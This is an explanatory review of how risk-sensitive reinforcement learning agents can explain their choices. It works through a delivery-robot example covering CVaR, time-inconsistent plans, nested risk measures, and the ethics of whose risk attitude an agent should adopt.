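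*Mean-variance Based Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Attention* (Kim, Lee and Woo, 2022) uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most influence an agent's decision. The agents trade off average return against its variance, and the paper reports from two-dimensional navigation experiments that the maps make agents interpretable at different levels of risk sensitivity. Such maps could show that information about the queue matters more to a cautious robot's decision, but not how much extra time the robot would accept to avoid the queue.

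*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows people when safety determined an action. It estimates two quantities for each action: the expected future reward from the task and the expected future penalty for safety violations. It then groups similar situations and draws the agent's behaviour as a graph, in which each group shows its estimates and arrows represent actions. If the agent has a separate safety policy that takes over when the estimated risk passes a threshold, the graph also labels each arrow "task decision" or "safety decision".

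At the fork, a customer who saw "safety decision" on the arrow to the road would learn that the robot didn't choose the road to save time. The customer would also need to know the threshold to predict the robot's next choice. Each label covers a group of situations and gives the policy that made most of the decisions there, so it can be wrong for a particular decision. The labels identified the right policy only 59 per cent of the time for one agent and 95 per cent of the time for another, but the task policy had made most of the second agent's decisions anyway.

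The graphs had other faults. They predicted 63 per cent of the actions of an agent with no safety method, but only 32 to 34 per cent for three agents with safety methods. Shefin and colleagues say in their introduction that the risk estimates have an error below 33.5 per cent, but their detailed results show errors of 33 to 63 per cent.

A better way to explain an attitude might be to show how behaviour changes with it. *TREX* (2026) does this for agents with several objectives. It samples an agent's behaviour under different user preferences, finds distinct patterns and measures how each pattern affects the objectives. These preferences concern trade-offs between objectives rather than risk, but a designer could apply the same idea to Théate and Ernst's agent by showing a customer its routes at several values of α.

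The table shows what a person would learn from each system at the fork.

| System | About the danger | About the attitude | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieder and colleagues | Whether the chance of a queue exceeds the limit | The limit | Simulations |
| Shefin and colleagues | Expected number of queues | Whether safety determined the choice | Simulations and 270 people |
| Théate and Ernst | All travel times with their probabilities | α and the size of the tail | Simulations |
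| Kim and colleagues | Which inputs mattered | Only what a comparison of maps suggests | Simulations |
| Davoodi and Komeili | What leads towards a queue | Nothing | Simulations and patient records |

### Tests with people

Shefin and colleagues tested nine combinations of explanation and safety method on 30 people each. Some saw only the estimates at particular moments, some saw a plain graph of the agent's behaviour, and some saw the full graph with the estimates and any labels. Everyone watched videos of an agent steering around obstacles, with and without an attacker who forced it into bad actions, then answered questions about what the agent would do at high risk, why it had acted as it did and whether it would reach its goal safely.

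For agents with a safety method, people who saw the full graph answered 77.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 73.7 per cent for the plain graph and 68.9 per cent for the estimates alone. For agents without one, people answered 60.4 per cent correctly with either graph. The full graph's advantage over the plain one is therefore small. Its size is also uncertain, because the plain graph's separate results for the three safety methods average 64.5 per cent rather than 73.7. The full graph also didn't consistently help people pick the safer of two agents. With one safety method, 70 per cent chose correctly after seeing the full graph and 83 per cent after the plain one.

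The question about the agent's reasons came closest to covering its risk attitude, since participants had to say whether it was pursuing the goal, avoiding danger or responding to the attack. They did not have to judge how much risk the agent would accept for a given gain.

People who know the same risks make different choices. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), Suresh, Taylor and colleagues asked 82 people at a university to choose between three paths through a shop during the COVID-19 pandemic. The shortest path took 5 minutes and passed the largest number of sick customers, and the longest took 20 minutes and passed the fewest. All participants saw the times, the number of sick customers, how ill they were and the chance that each would cough. Their choices ranged from always taking the shortest path to always taking the longest, and nobody chose the path with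 the best expected result in all nine trials.

Participants' scores on a risk-taking questionnaire were unrelated to the paths they chose. An owner who describes herself as cautious may therefore set a threshold that doesn't match her decisions. The participants were mostly engineering students in their twenties making hypothetical choices, so other groups might give more consistent answers.

Suresh and colleagues also asked what robots should explain. Of the 82 participants, 73 were interested in robots that explain themselves, and 26 mentioned the factors behind a decision. Suresh and colleagues conclude that most participants wanted to know how a robot weighs these factors against each other, but they didn't test whether such an explanation would help people predict the robot's choices.

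## Why might the agent choose differently in the same place at another time?

A customer who knows how a robot weighs time against danger may still see it take the bridge on Monday and the road on Tuesday, although neither route has changed. Many risk-sensitive agents should behave this way, because a risk attitude usually applies to the total for the whole run. The best action at the fork can therefore depend on what happened before the robot arrived.

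### A sample that spoils

Suppose the robot carries a medical sample that spoils after 45 minutes. It drives a first leg to the fork, then chooses the route that is quickest on average among those that cannot push the total time above 45 minutes.

| First leg | Worst total by the bridge | Total by the road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 45 min | 20 min | Bridge |
| 20 min | 60 min | 35 min | Road |
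| 32 min | 72 min | 47 min | The rule gives no answer |

After a 5-minute first leg, even a slow crossing gets the sample there in time, so the robot takes the bridge because it is faster on average. After 20 minutes, a slow crossing would ruin the sample, so the robot takes the road. After 32 minutes, neither route is safe, and the designer has to add a rule for such cases. If the rule is to maximise the chance of delivering a usable sample, the robot chooses the bridge, which gets the sample there in 42 minutes nine times out of ten.

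An explanation based only on the location is wrong. "I take the road here because the bridge can be slow" doesn't explain why the robot took the road after a 20-minute first leg, because the bridge can be just as slow after a 5-minute one. A listener who believed this explanation would expect the robot to take the road every time. The robot should say, "The first leg took 20 minutes, so a slow crossing would have spoiled the sample. If I had reached the fork within 5 minutes, I would have taken the bridge."

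A slow first leg may also be evidence of heavy traffic, which would make a slow crossing more likely. That could lead even a risk-neutral robot to choose the road, so the robot should explain whether it changed its estimate of the odds or only had less time to spare.

The robot rarely has to recount the whole trip to explain its choice. According to *Multivariate Utility Optimization* (Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer, 2019), an agent that maximises the expected utility of its total cost can choose the best action knowing only its current state, the cost so far and, if it discounts later costs, the discount so far. The paper extends this to agents with several kinds of cost, which need a running total for each. A robot whose utility depended jointly on time and battery wear might therefore have to mention both totals.

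### When the past drops out

The robot with exponential utility doesn't even need the running total, provided it doesn't discount. Exponential utility is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent multiplies every route's score by the same factor and so can't change their order. With g = 0.05, the certainty equivalents after a 5-minute first leg are 20.97 minutes by the bridge and 20 by the road. After a 20-minute first leg, they are 35.97 and 35. The robot takes the road both times and can explain its choice without mentioning the first leg.

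This makes the robot easier to explain but unsuitable for carrying the sample. After 5 minutes, it avoids the bridge even though crossing it could not have spoiled the sample. After 32 minutes, it takes the road, and the sample is certain to be spoiled when it arrives.

Discounting can make an agent's best choice in a state depend on when it gets there. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example, originally by Jaquette, in which an agent returns to the same state every second step and picks one of two gambles. The riskier gamble gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The safer one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The agent has an exponential utility, and each step halves the value of later rewards. Its best policy is to take the safer gamble on the first visit and the riskier one on every visit after that.

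The agent switches because its exponential certainty equivalent doesn't scale in proportion to the stakes. On the first visit, the bold gamble is worth 0.68 to the agent and the cautious one 1.10. By the second visit, discounting has cut the payoffs to a quarter, which makes the agent nearly risk-neutral. Without that discount, the bold gamble is now worth a sure 1.52 and the cautious one 1.26. Someone who saw only the first visit would call the agent cautious and mispredict every later choice. To explain the change, the agent would have to say that it discounts all rewards from the start of the run, so later gambles matter less and it takes more risk with them.

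An agent's goal can also make its choices depend on its past, whatever its risk attitude. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, confirm that an agent with an exponential criterion and an ordinary sum of costs needs to know only the current state and time to choose optimally. They also consider goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state. In their example, a robot tries to explore three rooms as evenly as possible, but entering one of them may damage it beyond repair. A risk-averse robot goes back and forth between the two safe rooms, while a risk-seeking one tries the third. For such goals, the best policy generally depends on where the agent has already been, even if the agent is risk-neutral. An explanation that attributed all such changes of behaviour to caution would therefore be wrong.

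### A plan that reverses

Before setting out, the sample robot could have listed what it would do after each possible first leg, and at the fork it would always still prefer the action it had listed. Some risk-sensitive agents would prefer a different action once they reached the fork.

Suppose a trip has a 50 per cent chance of a 20-minute delay. If that delay doesn't happen, the robot must choose between a detour that adds 7 minutes and a shortcut that is equally likely to add nothing or 10 minutes. The robot minimises the CVaR of the delay, which here is the average delay over the worst 80 per cent of outcomes.

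| When the robot judges | Detour | Shortcut | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15.125 min | 15.625 min | Detour |
| When the choice arrives | 7 min | 6.25 min | Shortcut |

At the start, the long delay takes up 50 of the 80 percentage points in the tail, and the worst of the remaining outcomes take up the other 30. The CVaR is (0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 7)/0.8 = 15.125 minutes with the detour and (0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 0)/0.8 = 15.625 minutes with the shortcut, so the detour is better. Once the robot has avoided the long delay, the worst 80 per cent covers only the outcomes still possible. The shortcut's CVaR is then (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0)/0.8 = 6.25 minutes, which is lower than the detour's 7, so the shortcut is better.

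Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if the original plan is still optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. This problem is not time-consistent. The robot has learned that the long delay didn't happen, but its plan already covered that case. Similarly, the risk-weighted robot committed to the bridge the evening before but would have taken the road in the morning.

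The conflict makes it hard for the robot to explain its choices consistently. In the morning, it could tell a customer that the detour was best for the worst 80 per cent of outcomes. An hour later, it could take the shortcut and give the same reason. Both statements would be correct, but the customer would probably conclude that the odds had changed or the robot had malfunctioned. Better wording can't fix this until the designer decides which of the two judgments the robot should follow.

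Some learning agents, such as Théate and Ernst's, do not settle that question because they apply the same risk measure again at every step. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, point out that the resulting policy may not be the best by any risk measure of the whole run, or by one that links the steps consistently. Such an agent would take the shortcut and could truthfully explain that one choice, but it could not claim that its policy gave the whole trip the best CVaR.

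### Keeping to the first plan

The simplest remedy is to make the robot follow its original plan. It then takes the detour and can say, "I chose this before setting out because it gives the best average over the worst 80 per cent of whole trips. If I judged only the rest of the trip, I would now take the shortcut."

Without the explanation's second sentence, a listener who knew only the risk measure and the current options would calculate 6.25 against 7 and think the robot had made a mistake. But the explanation also shows the weakness of commitment, since the robot is following a plan that is no longer best by its own risk measure. A customer who cares only about the remaining minutes can fairly complain, though the plan is still right for a company that judges the robot on whole trips.

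### Tracking the cost so far

The robot can also carry the relevant part of the past with it, so that the planned action is still the best one when the choice arrives. Moghimi and Ku use a formula for CVaR that makes this possible. For costs, it is

CVaR_α(C) = min_b { b + (1/α) E[max(C − b, 0)] }.

The number b is a threshold, and only the delay above it counts in the average. For the robot's best plan, b is 7 minutes, which gives 7 + (1/0.8) × 0.5 × 13 = 15.125 as before. Once the threshold is fixed, the robot is maximising an expected utility with a kink at 7 minutes, so it only has to remember the delay so far.

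When the robot reaches the choice, the delay so far is zero. The detour would bring the delay to exactly 7 minutes, which is not above the threshold, while the shortcut has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold by 3 minutes. The robot therefore takes the detour without having to override its own judgment. It can say, "Over the whole trip, I count only minutes of delay beyond the seventh. The detour adds none of those, and the shortcut might add three." This is easy to check, but a customer may well ask why the threshold is 7. The answer depends on every possible outcome of the trip, including the 20-minute delay that didn't happen.

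### Tracking the remaining risk level

Researchers have often avoided tracking the cost so far because it can take any value, which makes the calculation slow. A popular alternative is to track the risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes that the agent averages over, because it always lies between 0 and 1. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes how the risk level changes at each step. CVaR equals the average under the most unfavourable reweighting of the outcomes that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. If this reweighting multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the risk level changes from α to αξ.

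The robot starts at a risk level of 0.8, so the largest possible factor is 1.25. The long delay gets this factor, which raises the risk level there to 1. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the other branch gets a factor of 0.75, which lowers the risk level there to 0.6. Over the worst 60 per cent of the remaining outcomes, the shortcut's CVaR is 8.33 minutes, so the detour is better, as planned.

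The robot can now describe how its attitude changes. If it escapes the long delay, it becomes more cautious and looks at the worst 60 per cent of outcomes instead of the worst 80. If it suffers the delay, it becomes risk-neutral, because every outcome from then on is in the tail and counts equally. Many people would expect the opposite, since bad luck can make a robot more careful, as a slow first leg does for the robot with the sample. A listener told only that the robot "looks at the worst 80 per cent" could easily get both cases wrong.

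Moghimi and Ku use these changing levels to explain agents whose risk attitude is a weighted mix of CVaRs at different levels. Suppose a robot gives equal weight to the average delay and the CVaR over the worst 80 per cent. If it escapes the long delay on this trip, their formula narrows the tail to the worst 60 per cent but raises the weight on the average from 50 to 57 per cent, so neither "more cautious" nor "less cautious" describes the change well. Moghimi and Ku argue that such figures clarify the agent's preferences, because a criterion for the whole run doesn't directly show what the agent is trying to achieve halfway through.

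They use the risk levels only to explain a policy, and find the policy itself by tracking the accumulated reward. This caution is sensible, because the popular way of finding CVaR policies from risk levels can fail, no matter how finely the calculation divides the levels. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed this after several earlier papers had claimed that the method finds the best policy.

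Their counterexample needs only one decision. An agent starts in one of two situations with equal probability. In one, it can accept a sure 0 or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 otherwise. In the other, it receives 10. The agent tries to maximize its average over the worst half of outcomes. Accepting the 0 gives a value of 0 and gambling gives −14, so the best possible value is 0. The decomposition gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

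The error comes from the order of the choices. In the real problem, the agent picks its action, and the worst reweighting for that action then determines the score. The decomposition reverses this order, so the action can depend on the reweighting. It assigns the situation with the choice a risk level of 0.6, at which the gamble and the sure 0 are tied. An agent that broke the tie in favour of the gamble would report that the worst half of its runs averaged 4, when they averaged −14.

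Hau and colleagues also found that the decomposition is correct for calculating the CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the tracked risk level. It works for value at risk too, even when the agent searches for the best policy. A similar method for entropic value at risk, another measure of the tail, fails even for a fixed policy. Methods that track accumulated reward avoid the problem.

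Godbout and Durand trace the failure to how policies are evaluated when their actions do depend on the tracked level. For such a policy, the calculation can overstate the CVaR of the return, because the reweightings it uses at different steps may not combine into a single reweighting of whole runs. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting level, because the actions needed for one level conflict with those needed for another. They advise training a separate policy for each risk profile.

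This matters for the sensitivity analysis that Krajna and colleagues proposed. A designer might train one policy with an adjustable risk level, then show a customer what the robot would do at several settings. Some of what the customer sees could be wrong, because the policy may not be the best one for that setting. Solving the problem separately for each setting is safer.

### The same worst cases, different behaviour

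Even a correct CVaR may not determine what the agent does after a good start. Rigter and colleagues describe a problem in which the lowest possible CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is a cost of 10. Nine times out of ten, the agent reaches a state where it can choose between three actions. One has the lowest worst-case cost. Another has a lower average cost and never brings the total above 10. The third can bring the total to 20, which would raise the CVaR. Either of the first two gives the lowest CVaR, so "I minimise the worst tenth of results" doesn't explain why the agent picked one over the other.

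Tracking the risk level makes the agent oddly cautious after a good enough start, because the remaining level falls to zero and the standard method then minimises the worst-case cost. Rigter and colleagues instead let the agent take any action that keeps the cost so far plus the worst possible future cost within the value at risk of the original policy. Among those actions, it picks the one with the lowest average cost. The robot carrying the sample follows the same kind of rule, with 45 minutes as its limit.

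They compared the two versions over 20,000 simulated runs of each task. In one task, the agent started with 5 units of money and could bet in each of ten rounds. When both versions minimised CVaR over the worst fifth of runs, each averaged about 8 units at the end of those runs. Over all runs, the standard version averaged 17 units and the new one 24. The difference came mostly from games in which the agent had won a jackpot. The standard version then stopped betting, while the new one bet aggressively because it could no longer lose enough to fall into the worst fifth.

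In a stock-control task, the worst 2 per cent of runs made a profit of about 13 or 14 with either version, but the average profit rose from 114 to 150. The gain was much smaller for routes across Los Angeles based on real traffic data, where the average journey fell from 167 to 164 minutes.

Both versions start from a policy found with the decomposition that Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable, which may not always have the best possible CVaR, but this doesn't affect the point about explanation. Someone who watched the new version play cautiously and then bet heavily after a jackpot might think its attitude to risk had changed. The agent could explain, "I have won enough that further losses can't put this game among my worst results, so I am now playing for the highest average."

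### Nesting the risk

The remaining remedy changes the criterion so that plans don't reverse in the first place. Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, write a nested risk measure as

ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_T(Z_{T+1}))),

where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the costs of successive steps and each ρ measures risk at one step. The agent starts with the last step, replaces its uncertain cost with a single number and works backwards. If each step's measure depends only on the current state, then under mild conditions the agent can choose well from the state and time alone. The robot wouldn't have to mention earlier delays at all.

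With a nested CVaR at 80 per cent, the robot values the shortcut at 6.25 minutes when it has to choose, and uses that same figure to evaluate the whole plan at the start. The plan with the shortcut then scores (0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 6.25)/0.8 = 14.84 minutes, against 15.125 with the detour. The robot prefers the shortcut at both times, so it tells the customer the same thing in the morning and an hour later.

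However, over the worst 80 per cent of trips, the plan with the shortcut averages 15.625 minutes, not 14.84, which makes it worse than the detour. A customer who cares about the worst 80 per cent of whole trips would therefore get the wrong plan. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state that, without discounting, nested and whole-run criteria are equivalent for a family of measures that includes CVaR. This example shows that the claim is false for CVaR, though it is true for the exponential certainty equivalent.

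Nesting can also make an agent far more cautious than its stated risk level suggests. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) attributes this to the assumption that a worst case can occur at every step, whereas a measure of the whole run limits how bad the run can be in total. For two independent bridge crossings, a nested CVaR over the worst tenth gives 80 minutes, but the worst tenth of days average only 53 minutes. If the road beside each bridge took 28 minutes, a robot using the nested measure would take both roads, for a total of 56 minutes, while a robot that judged whole days would take both bridges.

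The nested robot could truthfully say, "At each step I look at the worst tenth of what could follow, and I judge the later steps the same way." It could not truthfully say that it was minimising the worst tenth of days. A customer would probably think the two statements mean the same thing, so the robot should also tell the customer the chance of an 80-minute day.

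## Whose risk attitude should the agent act on and report?

A robot can describe its rule accurately and still be too cautious, or not cautious enough, for the people it serves. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a philosophical overview, illustrates the problem with two treatments for a life-threatening condition. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The second loses fewer years on average, 1.8 instead of 2, but a reasonable patient could choose either. A doctor who knows the odds and how much the patient values each year still doesn't know which to choose for the patient.

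The overview describes three possible rules: the doctor may apply any reasonable risk attitude, must apply a particular one, such as risk neutrality, or must defer to the patient's own. Buchak's intuition is that we must defer to a person's risk attitude when we know it, while Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would for themselves. Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle the matter, since a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu found that people's predictions of what others would choose are largely unrelated to what they choose for those others.

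### Proxy or tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for whose risk attitude an AI agent should act on. In the first, the agent is a proxy that copies its user's risk attitude. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool whose developer sets or limits its risk attitude, and users choose from the available options, as employees do when they pick a retirement fund.

Many designs fall between the two. A developer could copy the user's attitude but rule out reckless ones, or start with a default that the user can partly adjust. The developer could also offer a menu of fixed attitudes, or make the agent more careful with large sums than with restaurant bookings.

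The case for a proxy depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins. The client has still lost something if she minds having risks taken with her savings, but not if her caution was only a strategy for getting money. A proxy respects the concern of someone who minds the risk itself. It also represents its user better in dealings with others. An assistant that arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents her if it takes chances she would never take.

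But copying an attitude doesn't always serve the user. A saver who makes the safe choice every time will very probably retire with less than one who holds some riskier investments. If she is also anxious about being poor in old age, a proxy can't defer to both her caution about each investment and her caution about retirement. Caution about one outcome can also lead to recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late and whose car therefore drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

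They conclude that the tool model has considerable strengths, because developers can exclude reckless settings and because individual risk attitudes are hard to measure. Its main drawback is that a menu of three settings will match few users exactly. The developer's own attitude to risk also influences which three are on it.

### One trip or a whole fleet

The proxy model assumes that the agent stands in for its user. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether it might instead stand in for a designer or regulator who controls many agents at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem. The user is deciding about a single trip, where human caution is often reasonable, while the designer is deciding about thousands. Thoma argues that the designer should make every agent risk-neutral, because this will almost certainly give better results in total.

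The earlier example of a hundred parcels supports her if slow crossings are independent. But if one traffic jam can delay all hundred robots, there is a 10 per cent chance that the deliveries will take 4,000 minutes instead of the 1,500 they would take by road, and making many trips does not reduce that risk. The argument for neutrality therefore depends on how independent the risks are.

Even when they are, the customer still waits for one parcel. Thoma considers two reasons to side with the customer. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across a fleet they don't control, and companies should perhaps not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree. But users may themselves prefer a common setting if they gain from coordination. For example, self-driving cars with a shared driving style could prevent traffic jams.

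Deferring to everyone can also conflict with getting the best total. Suppose a robot has two customers and can either toss a coin to decide who waits 10 minutes and who waits 40, or make both wait 26. If each has the attitude g = 0.05, the coin toss is as bad for each as a certain wait of 30.2 minutes, so both prefer to wait 26. But their combined wait is then 52 minutes instead of 50, so a company that wants the lowest total has to overrule both customers. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes several proofs of conflicts like this one. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues that choosing risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several.

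People's own risk attitudes may not be consistent enough for a designer to build into an agent. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, an abstract for a talk with the same title as Thoma's chapter, points out that people tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently. This is irrational under expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of the two attitudes should change.

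### When the user's attitude is unknown

When people's risk attitudes are unknown, Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious reasonable one. Clatterbuck and colleagues report her example of a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver would need the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but could fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if everyone turned out to prefer going without the repair.

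Clatterbuck and colleagues object that excessive caution also does harm. A client whose adviser is too careful loses a chance of higher returns and can fairly complain. Anyone who treats that loss as less serious than an equal loss of savings already assumes a strong form of risk aversion. At the fork, a cautious default would add an average of 2 minutes to a risk-neutral owner's trip, or about 12 hours over a year of daily trips. She might never notice, because no single trip would go badly wrong.

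Other philosophers also question how far the cautious default should reach. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen raises objections to an argument that extends this default to future people and concludes that preventing human extinction is less desirable, since continued survival carries significant risks. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even if it doesn't have the highest expected utility. The affected person must be able to accept the justification however the gamble turns out, which is easier when all the options are bad.

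If a robot uses a default risk attitude because it doesn't know the person's, it should say so. For example, it could say "I don't know how you feel about long delays, so I avoid them", which invites the person to correct it. If it said "I avoid long delays because you are cautious", it would be claiming to know something about the person that it doesn't.

### What developers owe to users and others

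A developer who chooses or limits an agent's risk attitude takes on some responsibility for the results. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care. A developer who never tests how an agent behaves at different levels of caution is negligent, and one who knows a setting is dangerous but takes no precautions is reckless. They recommend testing agents before release and giving users the results. Letting users make an informed choice shifts some responsibility to them, but a developer may still have to withhold some settings, such as one that would lead the agent to invest all of a client's money in lottery tickets.

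Developers also have duties to people who never chose the agent. A robot that hurries can injure pedestrians. Large numbers of risk-tolerant agents could drive up prices and push cautious people into taking more risk. These effects are a reason to limit the risks a proxy can take, even if it copies its user's risk attitude perfectly.

A developer isn't relieved of these duties just by asking the user to approve each decision. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The car warned its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before impact, and she was the only party to face criminal charges. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval counts only if the user has enough time and information to judge the plan. By the same reasoning, an explanation given after the robot has reached the bridge comes too late to make the crossing the customer's choice.

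### Measuring a person's attitude

A proxy needs information about its user's risk attitude in order to copy it, and a tool's user needs the same information to pick a suitable setting. Clatterbuck and colleagues review three sources of evidence: choices between hypothetical gambles, observed behaviour and self-report.

The best-known set of gambles comes from the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Participants make ten choices between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. Over the ten choices, the chance of the higher payment in both options rises from one in ten to certainty. A risk-neutral person picks the safer option four times and then switches, while a risk-averse person switches later. Across conditions, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent were neutral and 6 to 15 per cent were risk-seeking.

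A robot could give its owner a similar list, in which the chance of a slow crossing falls from 20 per cent in steps of 2 percentage points. If her attitude follows the exponential curve, an owner who first accepts the bridge at 8 per cent has a g between about 0.037 and 0.051. But an owner with the risk-weighted attitude r(p) = p² would switch at the same point, so the robot could not tell from the answers which rule to copy.

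Hypothetical answers are also a poor guide to real choices. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would receive the money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only with real payments. People are also more cautious when selling a gamble than when buying one. In a later review, Holt and Laury report that the ranking of participants from least to most cautious changes with the method. The same owner could therefore fall in the "careful" group on one questionnaire and the "bold" group on another.

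Clatterbuck and colleagues consider observed behaviour more valid because it avoids the gap between imagined and real choices. But the observer may not know what the person was choosing between. A log of someone's trades doesn't show which other investments she considered, so software may infer a preference from a comparison she never made.

The main evidence on self-report is a representative survey of about 22,000 people in Germany by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues. They found that simply asking people how willing they are to take risks gives a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude, and that the answers predict choices in experiments with real payments. Answers about areas such as driving, health, careers and money had correlations of about 0.5 with one another. A single underlying factor explained about 60 per cent of the variation, so someone can still be willing to take risks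 when travelling but cautious with a pension.

Holt and Laury's review, however, found little evidence that choices in such experiments explain the risks people say they take in everyday life. In the later shop study by Suresh and colleagues, questionnaire scores were unrelated to the paths people chose. This suggests that a robot shouldn't use a person's answer to a general question about risk to predict a specific kind of choice, though the study was small, used hypothetical choices, and doesn't refute the German survey.

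Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with a question answered on a scale from 0 to 10, then assigning the user to one of five broad classes and adjusting the agent separately for each kind of task. In their example, a traveller who answers 2 or 3 arrives four hours before an international flight, and one who answers 7 or 8 arrives two hours before. They haven't tested this scheme. The scale also gives only a ranking, so someone still has to decide whether a 3 means a g of 0.02 or 0.05, and that decision determines the route at the fork.

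It is also unclear which attitude to measure, because what people say, what they do and what would best serve their deeper values can all differ. *Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy* (2023) discusses a proposal by Nicholas Makins that doctors defer to patients' higher-order attitudes, roughly the attitudes to risk that patients want to have. An anxious patient who wishes she were bolder might then receive a riskier treatment than she would have picked. An agent that follows this approach would have to tell her that it acted on the risk attitude she wants to have rather than the one reflected in her usual choices.

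### Three cases at the fork

**The robot and its owner share a risk attitude.** Both have g = 0.05, and the robot takes the road. It can say, "The bridge is two minutes faster on average but takes 40 minutes one time in ten. You asked me to avoid long delays, so I took the road." The robot should include where the attitude came from, because the owner may have chosen the setting months ago for a different kind of parcel. If the robot inferred the attitude from her behaviour, "you asked me" would be false.

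**The developer has set a limit.** The owner wants the lowest average time, but the developer doesn't allow a g below 0.04, so the robot takes the road. It would be dishonest to say that the road suits her preferences. The robot should say that it would have taken the bridge under her setting, that the developer's limit ruled this out, and that the limit adds two minutes to her average time. It should also explain why the limit exists and whether she can change it. She may accept a limit that protects other people, but she may want a different robot if the limit only protects the developer from complaints.

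The limit can also work against a cautious person. A delivery company might make its whole fleet risk-neutral, so that the robot takes the bridge to a customer with g = 0.05. The robot should tell her that it would have taken the road if only her risk attitude counted, but the company sets it to minimise average time across all deliveries.

To check whether a limit affected a decision, the robot can solve the problem again with the user's recorded risk attitude. If the choice stays the same, the limit made no difference and the robot can leave it out of its explanation.

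**The robot has misjudged its owner.** Her g is 0.05, so she prefers the bridge when the road takes 17 minutes and the road when it takes 15. During roadworks the road took 17 minutes, and she sent the robot over the bridge twenty times. Those trips showed only that her g was below about 0.062, but the robot concluded that she cared only about the average. Now the road takes 15 minutes again, and the robot still chooses the bridge.

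Solving the problem again can't reveal this error, because the recorded attitude is itself wrong. The robot can't be expected to admit a mistake it doesn't know about, but it can present its view of her as an estimate and give the evidence: "I assumed that you want the lowest average time, because you chose the bridge on twenty trips when the road took 17 minutes." She can then see why the evidence was weak. Once she corrects the robot, it should describe its earlier choice as a misjudgment instead of suggesting that her preferences have changed.

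Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a particularly bad outcome, an agent could check its estimate by telling the user how likely that outcome was and asking whether she still wants it to make such decisions. This is more informative than asking whether she liked the result. But if the robot asks only after slow crossings, it will get her answers when she is most annoyed. It should also ask after some of the fast crossings, since it took the same gamble on those.

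### Finding the right thing to correct

An owner who dislikes a decision may disagree with the robot about the probabilities, how much the outcomes matter or how much risk to accept. Suppose she is risk-neutral, her parcel contains documents and the bridge is slow one time in ten. She would take the bridge, but the robot takes the road.

| Source of disagreement | Why the robot took the road | What the owner should correct |
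|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | It thinks the bridge is slow one time in five | The estimate, by supplying traffic records |
| Values | It thinks the parcel is hot food that a long delay would spoil | The description of the parcel |
| Risk | It accepts a longer average trip to avoid a very long one | The risk setting |

Changing the robot's risk attitude to make up for a wrong probability estimate can improve one trip but make others worse. If the robot overestimates the chance of a slow crossing, the owner could still get it to take the bridge by making it risk-seeking, with g = −0.02, so that it rates the bridge at 14.7 minutes. But at another bridge that really is slow one time in five, the robot would make the same choice and take a route that averages 16 minutes instead of one that always takes 15.

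Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point by adding a third diner, Tate, to the restaurant example. Kate avoids her preferred restaurant only because she might not get a table, while Tate avoids it because he dislikes the food. An assistant that had watched only their choices could treat them alike, even though Kate would want to go if the restaurant started taking bookings and Tate wouldn't.

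The robot can help its owner by stating all three assumptions separately. It might say, "I think the bridge is slow one time in ten. I assume that every minute of delay matters equally to you, and that you would accept a slightly longer trip to avoid a very long one." If one is wrong, she knows which to change.

### The precedent of investment advice

Financial firms have long had to describe the risks they take with other people's money. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a comparison of three model portfolios by the American broker Charles Schwab. On hypothetical figures for 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14.0 per cent, and the aggressive one returned 10.0 per cent with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. An investor can see roughly how much larger the loss in a bad period would have been for each extra percentage point of return,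 without learning any decision theory. The firm has also limited the choice, since none of the portfolios is all shares or all bonds.

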